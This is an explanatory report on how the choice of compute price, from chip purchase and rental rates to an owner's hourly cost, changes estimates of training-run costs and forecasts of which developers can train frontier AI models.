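# Which price of compute matters for forecasting who can train frontier AI systems

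## How a price of compute becomes the cost of a training run

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations on specialised chips. This calculating capacity is called compute, and it is usually the biggest expense in building a top model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development cost of four well-known models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and attributes 47–64% to computing hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy.

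A forecast of who will be able to train such models therefore needs a price to convert the number of calculations into dollars. But an hour on the same type of chip can cost one buyer several times what it costs another, and the largest buyers mostly keep their terms secret.

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains models near the largest scale of the day. A smaller developer is any company, university or government body that does not. Diffusion happens when the ability to train a given level of AI system spreads from frontier labs to smaller developers.

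### Chips, operations and hours

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, though Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU. The H100 came out in 2022 and is no longer the fastest, but analysts still use it to compare computing capacity. *Trends in AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI (updated November 2026), puts the largest known data center at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning that it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, whatever chips it contains.

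A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The total depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data it trains on. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text the model reads. By that rule, a model with one trillion parameters that reads about 17 trillion fragments takes roughly 10^26 FLOP to train.

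Every accelerator has a peak speed, which its maker publishes. For the H100 it is 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. "16-bit" describes how much memory each number takes up, and the chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. "Dense" means that the chip does all the multiplications. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips some of the zeros. Large training runs rarely use sparse arithmetic, so a forecaster who relies on that figure will halve the estimated cost of every run.

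No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. This is different from the share of hours that a chip is in use, so a chip that runs around the clock for a month can still have a utilization of 40%.

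Providers rent out compute by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one accelerator for one hour. Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, own much of the compute for rent. Epoch AI estimates that five firms it classes as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Some frontier labs rent most of the compute they use, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a lab uses from the compute it owns.

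### The formula, and one example

With these terms the cost of a run takes one line:

> cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The bracketed term is the amount of work one chip does in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the size of the run by this amount gives the number of GPU-hours, and multiplying that by the price per GPU-hour gives the cost in dollars.

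An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilization it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 in an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 70 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish it in 29 days and a cluster of 10,000 in a little under ten months. At the same price per GPU-hour, the calculated cost is the same for both.

Two rental prices for the H100 are $2.35 and $10.08 an hour (see "On-demand, interruptible and reserved rental prices" for where they come from). The run costs about $165 million at the lower price and about $708 million at the higher one, which is 4.3 times as much for the same chips and the same calculations.

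The other terms in the formula are also uncertain, but mostly less so than the price. If utilization is 30% instead of 40%, the run needs 94 million GPU-hours and costs about $220 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour. At 50%, it needs 56 million and costs about $132 million. The FLOP count is less certain than utilization because many labs no longer publish it. When nothing better is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is a large error but still about half the ratio between the two prices.

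Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only a model's final run, and the example does the same, so the formula leaves out experiments and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that including them brings the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run.

### How large the biggest runs of 2026 are

The largest training run with a public compute estimate is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts it at nearly 10^27 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023. Bhatia warns that these are estimates, since the big AI companies give no details of their training. By that estimate, Astra's run used close to ten times the compute of the worked example. On H100s it would take about 700 million GPU-hours, which would cost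 $1.65 billion at the lower price or $7.1 billion at the higher one.

OpenAI did not use H100s, though, so neither figure is what it paid. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company called this its largest training run and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Grace Blackwell systems, a later Nvidia generation. A Blackwell GPU in such a system peaks at about 2,500 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, two and a half times the H100's peak. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would take just under four months to do 10^27 FLOP. That is a plausible length for a training run, so the compute estimate and the chip count are at least consistent.

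Before Astra, the record in Epoch AI's list was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five times the example.

Anthropic's training runs look much smaller. In early December 2026 its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often far less, including models that had advanced the frontier of capability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied there that, because McCandlish wrote "most", Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

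The example uses about a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, but more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 releases. A developer able to pay for 10^26 FLOP could cover the final run of many of the year's leading models, if it also had Anthropic's methods, but would fall far short of Astra. A forecaster should therefore say whether "frontier" means a scale or a level of ability before choosing a price.

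The cost of training a frontier model also rises each year. Epoch AI finds that since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold a year. Cost grows more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more computation as chips improve.

### The kinds of price

Estimates of what a given training run cost depend on how its compute is priced. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training the frontier models of 2015 to 2023 in two ways. They first added the value the hardware lost during each run to the cost of electricity. They then multiplied the chip-hours by a cloud company's posted rental price from about that time. The rental method gave costs about twice as high on average. They consider it a less accurate guide to what labs paid, because the labs mostly owned their hardware or had private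 rental agreements.

The two methods give similar growth rates, with costs rising 2.4-fold a year for owned hardware and 2.5-fold for rented, so either can be used to estimate how fast costs are rising. The choice matters more for a diffusion forecast, which compares the cost of a run with a developer's budget, because a twofold or fourfold difference in cost can change whether the developer can afford the run.

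Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million, while the run itself used up about $40 million of hardware value and energy. The hardware could still be used for other work afterwards, but someone had to pay for it before the run could start.

The table lists the prices that a forecaster is likely to meet.

| Price | Who pays it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price, per chip | A person or small team that buys single cards from a shop | The card and the retailer's margin. The buyer supplies the rest of the computer, the power and the cooling |
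| List price, per chip, server or hour | Buyers too small to bargain. For large buyers it is where talks begin | Whatever the seller's public offer covers, before any negotiation |
| Negotiated bulk price, per chip, server or hour | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and frontier labs | A large order of chips or a large block of rented capacity, on terms that usually stay secret |
| On-demand price, per hour | Start-ups, researchers and anyone who needs chips at short notice | The chip, its server, network, power and upkeep, with no commitment and no planned interruption |
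| Interruptible price, per hour | Users whose work can stop and restart | The same service, except that the provider may take the capacity back |
| Reserved price, per hour | Firms with a steady need, frontier labs among them | The same service for a fixed term of months to years. The customer pays for idle hours too |
| Owner's hourly cost | Firms that own their hardware | Loss of value, financing, power and operation, with no cloud company's profit on top |

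These categories overlap. A posted on-demand rate is also a list price, and a lab that commits to 50,000 chips for three years pays a price that is both reserved and negotiated in bulk. The rows also measure different things. A price per chip buys hardware that will work for years, while an hourly rental price already covers energy and the connections between chips, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) note in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*. Dividing a chip's price by the hours in its life and comparing the result with a rental price therefore makes owning look cheaper than it is. The term "spot" is also ambiguous, because clouds use it for interruptible capacity and market reports use it for any current short-term price.

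Outsiders often have to work with an implied price as well, which is a disclosed payment divided by the estimated number of GPU-hours it bought. For example, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), from the start-up Magic, puts one of the company's training runs at about half the compute of GPT-3, or roughly $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200, a Grace Blackwell system. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips ran at 40% utilization, Magic's run needed about 44,000 GPU-hours, and the implied price is over $11 per GPU-hour. At 20% utilization, the hours double and the implied price falls below $6. Outsiders seldom know the utilization, and that uncertainty carries over to the implied price.

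The same post provides a rough check on the worked example. Scaling Magic's figure in proportion to compute puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $320 million. Scaling a second Magic run, which used ten times as much compute and cost about $4 million, gives a figure closer to $250 million. Both estimates fall within the example's range of $165 million to $708 million. These are one company's rounded numbers for a newer chip, so they are weak evidence of which end of the range is right for anyone else.

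### Average cost, marginal cost and the question for forecasters

Even a lab that knows exactly what it pays can calculate two different costs for a GPU-hour. Suppose a lab reserves 1,000 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each (the numbers are invented). It pays about $17.5 million for 8.76 million GPU-hours. If it uses only 7 million of them, its average cost, the total bill divided by the hours used, is about $2.50 per GPU-hour.

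Marginal cost is the cost of using one more unit, in this case one more hour of compute. While the lab has idle chips that it has already paid for, the marginal cost is zero. Later in the year, when every reserved chip is busy and the only extra hours on sale are on-demand ones at $5, the marginal cost is $5, although the average cost has hardly changed.

The lab could instead take the hour from another use, such as serving paying customers. It would then give up what those customers would have paid, even though it receives no invoice for that amount. This is the opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same compute. For a busy lab, it can be well above any contract price.

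A lab deciding whether to make its next run slightly larger should look at the marginal cost, including opportunity cost. An investor judging whether the whole business is profitable will care about the average cost. For a university that owns no accelerators, the relevant price is what a cloud company will charge, and the company might refuse a request for 20,000 chips at once.

When the formula starts from a budget, the price determines how much compute a developer can buy. With $300 million to spend on H100 time, a developer gets about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at $2.35 an hour, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took. At $10.08 an hour, it gets about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice what GPT-4 took. A forecaster using the lower price would count that developer among those able to train a model of the Claude class today, while one using the higher price would not.

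## Consumer, list and negotiated prices of chips

Hourly rental prices depend on purchase prices, because someone has to buy a chip before anyone can rent it out. Purchase prices vary widely. Nvidia's B200, a data-center GPU of the Blackwell generation, costs about $6,400 to make. A small buyer pays about $75,000 for one, including its share of the server, and large buyers pay something in between.

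### What a chip costs to make

Nvidia does not publish its production costs, so outsiders estimate them by adding up the costs of the parts. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the total to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor that supplies it with data. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit, adds $1,100. The processor accounts for less than 15% of the total.

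Epoch AI built these figures from public reports and assumed ranges. The B200 has 192 GB of memory, at about $15 per GB. Its two processor dies come from silicon wafers that cost about $17,000 each, and between 40% and 70% of the dies on a wafer work. Epoch AI assumes that 5–35% of finished packages fail testing, which wastes the memory and dies inside. The estimated cost is $5,700 to $7,300 for the chip module alone, excluding research, software and networking. According to TechRadar, the investment firm Raymond James estimated that the B200 costs over $6,000 to make and the older H100 costs $3,320.

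Gross margin is the share of the selling price that remains after production cost, which gives a simple relation:

> price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

At $32,000, a B200 would earn Nvidia a gross margin of 80%. Nvidia reported a slightly lower margin for the whole company, 74.8%, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Part of the gap is probably due to Nvidia selling most Blackwell chips inside larger assemblies, which likely carry lower margins.

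At a 75% margin, a chip sells for four times what it costs to make. If Nvidia keeps that margin, an extra $1,000 of memory adds $4,000 to the price. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to estimate how much more the H200, an H100 with more memory, should cost.

### What small and large buyers pay

The best evidence on bulk prices is for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and H200. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said in late 2025 that it had sold 4 million of them outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Both numbers look rounded, and Epoch AI estimates an average closer to $30,000 from its model of Nvidia's revenue. Its yearly estimates are about $30,700 in 2023, $28,200 in 2024 and $25,600 in 2025.

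A GPU also needs a server. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and the whole server about $270,000, or about $34,000 per GPU. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them.

The public listings for H100 servers that Epoch AI collected generally come to about $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend over time. SemiAnalysis's figure for 2023 was close to that, but by 2025 SemiAnalysis put the price for hyperscalers at $190,000 per server, or under $24,000 per GPU. A forecaster who followed only the public listings would have missed this fall of about 30% in what the largest buyers paid. These figures are a few analysts' estimates rather than invoices, but they are consistent with even large buyers having little bargaining power during the 2023 shortage and gaining some as supply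 improved.

Buyers of Blackwell chips usually purchase an NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with its own processors and networking. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, depending on whether the buyer is a hyperscaler or a neocloud. The bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million. Apple, which is not a large buyer of AI hardware, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each rack with the later GB300 chips. By HSBC's figures, a GB300 rack costs about 15% more than a GB200 rack, so the better chip may account for most or all of Apple's apparent premium.

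Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the retail price of a new server with eight B200s at $600,000, or $75,000 per GPU, using prices from March 2026. They were comparing new hardware with "DumpsterCluster", a 128-GPU cluster they built from second-hand parts. They call the figure the manufacturer's suggested price, but Epoch AI thinks Nvidia may not have published such a price for a flagship AI product since 2020, so it is safer to treat it as one quotation.

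| Purchase | Price per GPU | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of a B200 | $5,700–7,300 | Chip module | Estimate, cited early 2026 |
| B200 on its own | $30,000–40,000 | Chip | Huang, March 2024 |
| GB200 in an NVL72 | $36,000 (HSBC) or $44,000–49,000 (SemiAnalysis) | Share of the rack and its internal network | Estimates, cited early 2026 |
| GB300 in an NVL72, bought by Apple | $51,000–55,000 | Share of the rack and its internal network | Reported price, cited early 2026 |
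| B200 in an eight-GPU server, retail | $75,000 | Share of the server | March 2026 |

On SemiAnalysis's figures, a retail buyer pays 1.5 to 1.7 times as much per GPU as the buyer of a rack. This gap is much smaller than the 4.3-fold gap between the two rental prices in the worked example, but it still matters at scale. The 100,000 H100s that would finish the example run in 29 days would cost about $2.4 billion at the hyperscalers' 2025 price and $3.5 billion at the listed price, though few sellers would quote the listed price for an order that large.

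A small buyer can also turn to used chips. According to Cao and colleagues, a second-hand H100 cost $18,500 without a server in March 2026. The V100, a 2018 data-center GPU that launched at $10,000, cost $60 when bought in batches. An old chip can still be expensive to run, because it uses far more electricity for the same work.

### How the memory shortage raised prices

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Only three companies supply high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out and the bottleneck as likely to last through 2027.

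Large buyers also face higher prices. In August 2026, customers learned that Nvidia systems shipped from early 2027 would cost over 15% more, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the notice went to Nvidia's biggest customers and that memory prices caused the increase.

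Nvidia seems to be absorbing some of the cost increase before passing the rest on. It expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the quarter before the price rise, according to the summary of its filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Production costs would then take 28 or 29 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 25. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, links the company's new pricing strategy for its next fiscal year to rising costs.

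The same memory makers supply phones, personal computers and gaming cards, so a gaming card's launch price from before the memory shortage is probably lower than what shops charge now. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* describes how American trade associations for carmakers, retailers, medical-device makers and others asked the Trump administration in June 2026 to address the shortage.

### Gaming cards and data-center chips

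Gaming cards can do the same arithmetic as data-center chips and appear to cost less. The RTX 5090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999. The comparison below shows that price alongside Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for the H100 and the middle of its range for the GB200. None of the three prices includes the rest of the computer.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | GB200, per GPU |
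|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,999 | $25,600 | about $37,000 |
| Peak speed, trillion dense 16-bit operations per second | 210 | 989 | 2,500 |
| Price per trillion operations per second | $9.50 | $26 | $15 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Price per GB of memory | $62 | $320 | $190 |
| Link to other chips, both directions together | 128 GB per second | 900 GB per second | 1,800 GB per second |
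| Maximum power | 575 watts | 700 watts | 1,200 watts |

At its launch price, the RTX 5090 gaming card offers the cheapest peak speed and memory. But shops have often charged well above that price, and above about $3,100 the card costs more per unit of peak speed than a GB200 bought in bulk. A buyer who would otherwise pay $75,000 for a B200 in a server has a much stronger reason to choose gaming cards.

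Problems arise when thousands of chips have to work on one model. Training normally requires about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameters and the running totals that the training method uses to adjust them. A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs 16,000 GB before it processes any text. Spread evenly, that fills the memory of 500 RTX 5090s, 200 H100s or 84 GB200s.

The chips also have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Nvidia's data-center chips do this over a dedicated connection called NVLink. The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, so its data passes through the computer's ordinary expansion slot, at a seventh of the speed of the H100's NVLink. Slower links lower utilization, so the RTX 5090's advantage in price per unit of peak speed shrinks or disappears.

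Electricity and space add to the cost. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 470,000 RTX 5090s, which could draw 270 megawatts, compared with 70 megawatts for the H100s. Some developers do pool scattered consumer cards for smaller training runs (see "What smaller developers need besides an affordable price").

Nvidia's licence terms are a further obstacle. Since late 2017, the licence for the driver software of its GeForce gaming cards has excluded use in data centers, except for blockchain processing, and the cards need that software to train a model. Some small rental services offer gaming cards anyway, but a lab that plans to spend billions of dollars is unlikely to risk a licence dispute with its main supplier to use slower hardware.

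### Chips that Google and Amazon design themselves

A firm that designs its own accelerators avoids Nvidia's margin, though it usually pays a smaller margin to a partner. Google designs the TPU with the chip company Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. At a 60% margin, Google pays $2,500 for a chip that costs $1,000 to make.

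By this method, the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it. Other analysts' estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000. SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 costs even less, about $4,000 per chip. It has roughly two-thirds of an H100's peak speed and a similar amount of memory. Amazon owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, and its outside design partners reportedly earn much less than Broadcom does.

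According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Amazon's Trainium2 in late 2025 bought 4.4 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, and a dollar spent on Google's sixth-generation TPU bought 5.9 times as much. The ratio for Nvidia's GB200 was 1.8. As Epoch AI points out, the ratios for the in-house chips overstate their advantage because they compare Amazon's and Google's procurement costs with Nvidia's market prices. They also leave out the years of design work that Google and Amazon pay for.

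The advantage shrinks once networks, buildings and power are included, because companies pay for these whoever designed the chip. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports Google's claim that an Ironwood chip costs it about 44% less to own than a GB200 server. On purchase price alone, the saving would be about two-thirds, for a chip with nearly the same peak speed.

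Outside customers do not get the internal price either. In May 2026 Google Cloud rented the sixth-generation TPU on demand for $2.70 an hour. Google pays about $4,100 for that chip, so the rent would match the purchase price after about 1,500 hours, or two months of continuous use. The rent also has to cover servers, power and idle time, so this comparison does not measure Google's profit, but it does show that $4,100 is a poor guide to what a smaller developer would pay to use a TPU.

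The distinction matters for Anthropic, which uses both companies' chips. Amazon expanded its Trainium fleet largely to serve Anthropic, and in October 2025 Anthropic committed to using up to one million TPUs. Anthropic benefits from the low production cost only to the extent that the two companies pass on the savings in its contracts. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is the clearer case of a developer whose parent company pays the internal price.

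### Launch prices in early forecasts

Early forecasters had little information about bulk prices, so they used launch prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of 124 training runs from 2009 to 2022. Its main method was to fit a trend line to the price-performance (peak speed per dollar of purchase price) of 470 gaming and data-center GPUs, then use the trend's value on the date each AI system came out. On this trend, price-performance doubled about every two and a half years.

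For 48 of the systems, the study also estimated costs from the price and speed of the Nvidia GPU that trained them. These estimates were about twice as high on average. The mixture of cards is one likely reason, because gaming cards offer more peak speed per dollar. Timing is another, because developers buy their hardware months or years before they publish a system, when a dollar buys less computing speed. The two methods gave similar growth rates, roughly 3.2-fold and 2.8-fold a year, and the study attributed the difference between the rates to the smaller sample.

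As in Cottier and colleagues' later comparison, the choice of price changed the level of costs much more than their growth. The 2023 study also forecast when the most expensive training run would pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. Simple extrapolation gave 2032, and assuming slower growth gave 2040. Doubling the starting cost would bring the first date forward by about seven months and the second by a year and a half. But if a run costs twice as much as forecast, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait for price-performance to double once more, which takes two and a half years on the same trend.

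Later estimates, such as Rahman's (2024) *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, dropped the gaming cards. For its trend in leading data-center hardware, Epoch AI takes the launch price of an Nvidia server with eight GPUs, divides it by eight and adjusts for inflation. The resulting price per GPU includes a share of the rest of the server, but it is still Nvidia's asking price at launch, before any bulk discount or later price cut.

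In August 2026 Epoch AI published a series for performance per dollar that weights each chip by the money spent on it in each quarter. It uses an H100 price that falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. It grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The series is a weak basis for a long extrapolation because it covers three years and contains one such jump. It also still uses the internal prices of TPUs and Trainium.

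If progress continues at 30% a year, the hardware cost of a given training run will fall tenfold in nearly nine years, compared with just under six at 49%. Nvidia's announced 15% price increase has a smaller effect, cancelling about four months of progress at 49% a year, or six months at 30%.

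## What an hour costs a lab that owns its hardware

A lab that buys its own accelerators pays for them once and uses them for years, so it has no hourly price until someone works one out. The simplest way is to imagine owning a server for one year. The lab buys it, runs it for twelve months and sells it for less than it paid. Meanwhile, the money spent on the server earns no interest elsewhere, or the lab pays interest on a loan. The lab also pays for electricity, for space in a data center, and for staff and repairs. Dividing all this by the hours of use gives the owner's hourly cost:

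> owner's hourly cost = (purchase price × (interest rate + yearly rate of loss of value) + yearly power, hosting and operation) / hours in use per year

The purchase price includes each chip's share of the server and the network. The cost is divided only by the hours a chip is in use, because an idle chip loses value about as fast as a busy one.

In later years, the server's remaining value takes the place of the purchase price. To get a single figure for the whole life of the hardware, analysts usually replace the interest rate and the loss of value with a capital recovery factor. This is the level yearly payment that repays one dollar, with interest, over the hardware's life:

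> capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the life in years. At 9.33% over five years the factor is 0.259, so each dollar of hardware costs about 26 cents a year.

### A worked example

Feng and Stiller (2026) needed an hourly hardware cost for *Who Pays for Thinking?*, a study of how AI services bill their users. They assumed a server with eight GPUs, in use for 70% of hours, which comes to 49,056 busy GPU-hours a year.

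| Item | Assumption | Per year | Per busy GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and interest | $285,000 server plus 18% for network and storage, repaid over five years at 9.33% | $87,200 | $1.78 |
| Operation | 3.5% of the hardware cost | $11,800 | $0.24 |
| Hosting | $150 per kW per month, for 10.2 kW of server power × 1.1 | $20,200 | $0.41 |
| Total before energy | | $119,200 | $2.43 |

Feng and Stiller round the result to $2.40. The cost falls to $1.90 if the GPUs are in use 90% of the time and rises to $3.40 at 50%. These figures are scenarios built from public prices, not from any company's accounts.

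Energy adds little to the hourly cost. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment use about 1.3 kWh per hour in a large training run, by Epoch AI's estimates. That electricity costs 11 cents at the average American industrial price and 19 cents at the price Feng and Stiller assume, 15 cents per kWh.

The purchase price matters much more. The example's $285,000 is close to publicly listed prices for H100 servers, so it describes a buyer without much bargaining power. At the $190,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated for hyperscalers in 2025, the same calculation gives $1.76 per GPU-hour. The 70 million GPU-hours of a 10^26 FLOP run would then cost about $123 million before energy, instead of $171 million.

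Interest rates have a fairly small effect on the hourly cost. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt that pays for TPU systems leased to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover losses on most of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and the largest part of this backed debt carries 5.75% interest. The riskiest part of the debt has no backing and carries 8.5%. In the worked example, moving from 8.5% to 5.75% saves only about 12 cents per GPU-hour. Even at 15%, which a small firm without such a backer might face, a GPU-hour would cost $2.70. A small firm may find it harder to get a loan at all than to afford the interest.

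### Why rents should settle near the owner's cost

Suppose many firms can buy chips at the same price and there are enough chips for all of them. If rents are well above the owner's cost, a firm can profit by buying more servers and renting them out, and the extra supply pushes rents down. If rents are below that cost, firms stop buying and retire old servers, and rents recover. Over time, rents should therefore stay close to an efficient owner's cost, including a normal return on investment.

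Rents can take years to adjust to cost. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a surge in demand can keep rents above cost for at least that long. Rents can also stay below cost for years, because an owner who has already paid for a server will rent it out at any price that covers electricity and upkeep. *The Second Contract*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), puts the floor for an installed rack at the rent where the owner would do just as well to switch it off. The ceiling is what it would cost the customer to produce the same hour itself. In a shortage, that ceiling does little to limit rents, since the customer may be unable to get the chips or the power.

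If rental prices stay above cost, the cause is either scarcity or market power. In a shortage, providers have no capacity left to rent, whereas a provider with market power can keep its price high while some of its capacity sits idle. The evidence from early 2026 points to scarcity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for the H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. An owner who bought the hardware at hyperscaler prices would have a cost of $1.76 an hour plus energy, slightly more than the October rental price. At the March price, that owner could have earned about 25% over cost, but an owner who had paid the listed price for the hardware would still have made a small loss.

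The purchase price of the hardware includes Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, so rents can be close to the owner's cost even if the supply chain as a whole is not competitive. When Nvidia raises its prices during a shortage, new hardware costs owners more, and some of the profit goes to Nvidia instead of the cloud company.

### Epoch AI's 2024 comparison

The ownership method of Cottier and colleagues is the best-known attempt to estimate owners' costs from outside. It counts electricity and the hardware's loss of value as the cost of each run. They started with the price of the chips and the rest of the server, and added 23% for the network between servers. They then assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer GPUs improve in performance per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves about 72% of the value after one year.

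The method gave the $40 million already mentioned for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The Gemini figure is less certain because Google does not sell TPUs and the study had to estimate their cost to the company, at about $5,000 each. The study's 90% range is 0.2 to 5 times the central estimate for models trained on TPUs, and 0.3 to 4 times for those trained on GPUs.

The rental method mostly used posted prices for three-year commitments, because quotes from cloud companies suggested that these were closest to what developers pay. If rents are always about double the owner's cost, the two grow at about the same rate, which would explain why the two methods give different cost levels but nearly the same growth rate.

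Much of the twofold gap probably comes from costs that the ownership method leaves out, rather than from the cloud companies' profit. Cottier and colleagues did not count interest, the data center building, its staff or maintenance. They also divided the yearly loss of value by all 8,760 hours in a year, so idle time added nothing to the hourly cost. At Feng and Stiller's hardware price, a 28% loss of value in the first year comes to $1.32 per hour by that method. With interest, hosting, operation and idle time included, the cost is $3.18, more than twice as much, so the omissions are large enough to explain the whole gap.

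Cottier and colleagues also checked their methods against two models whose costs were partly public. Meta's OPT-175B cost about $1.98 million to train, according to its developers' logbook. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the ownership method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, Cottier and colleagues inferred a cost of about $1.2 million from the project's grant and energy records. The rental method gave about $2 million and the ownership method $0.8 million. Two models are too few to show which method is better for a frontier lab, and neither came from a company like OpenAI or Google. But the ownership estimate was too low both times, which is a reason not to treat $40 million as the full cost of GPT-4's compute.

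### Current estimates

In Epoch AI's later estimate for xAI's Grok 4, renting and owning cost the same. Epoch AI puts the training run at 246 million H100-hours. Renting at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour would cost $490 million. Owning would also cost $490 million, counting the hardware's loss of value and 310 GWh of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kWh. Either way, a GPU-hour costs about $2. One likely reason the gap in the 2024 study doesn't appear here is that the rental prices used were lower relative to the cost of the hardware. The number of GPU-hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague, but an error there would affect both methods about equally.

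Grok 4's cost is about twelve times the GPT-4 estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and similarly finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

These figures cover only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. A lab has to own or rent the hardware for all of that work.

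For newer chips, Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data center owned by a hyperscaler, with one gigawatt of computing equipment in Nvidia GB200 racks. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost, in figures from May 2026, at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Epoch AI converts the up-front spending into a yearly cost using a capital recovery factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. The total is $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion under the model's assumptions.

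Turning this into an hourly cost requires the number of GPUs that a gigawatt supports. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates from the research firm Bernstein of about $35 billion for a gigawatt and $5.9 million for a GB200 rack with its share of the building. Those figures imply roughly 5,900 racks, or 427,000 GPUs. Dividing a gigawatt by a rack's power draw of about 130 kW gives a higher count of around 550,000 GPUs. If the GPUs are in use 70% of the time, each hour of use costs about $3.25 per GPU with the lower count and $2.50 with the higher one.

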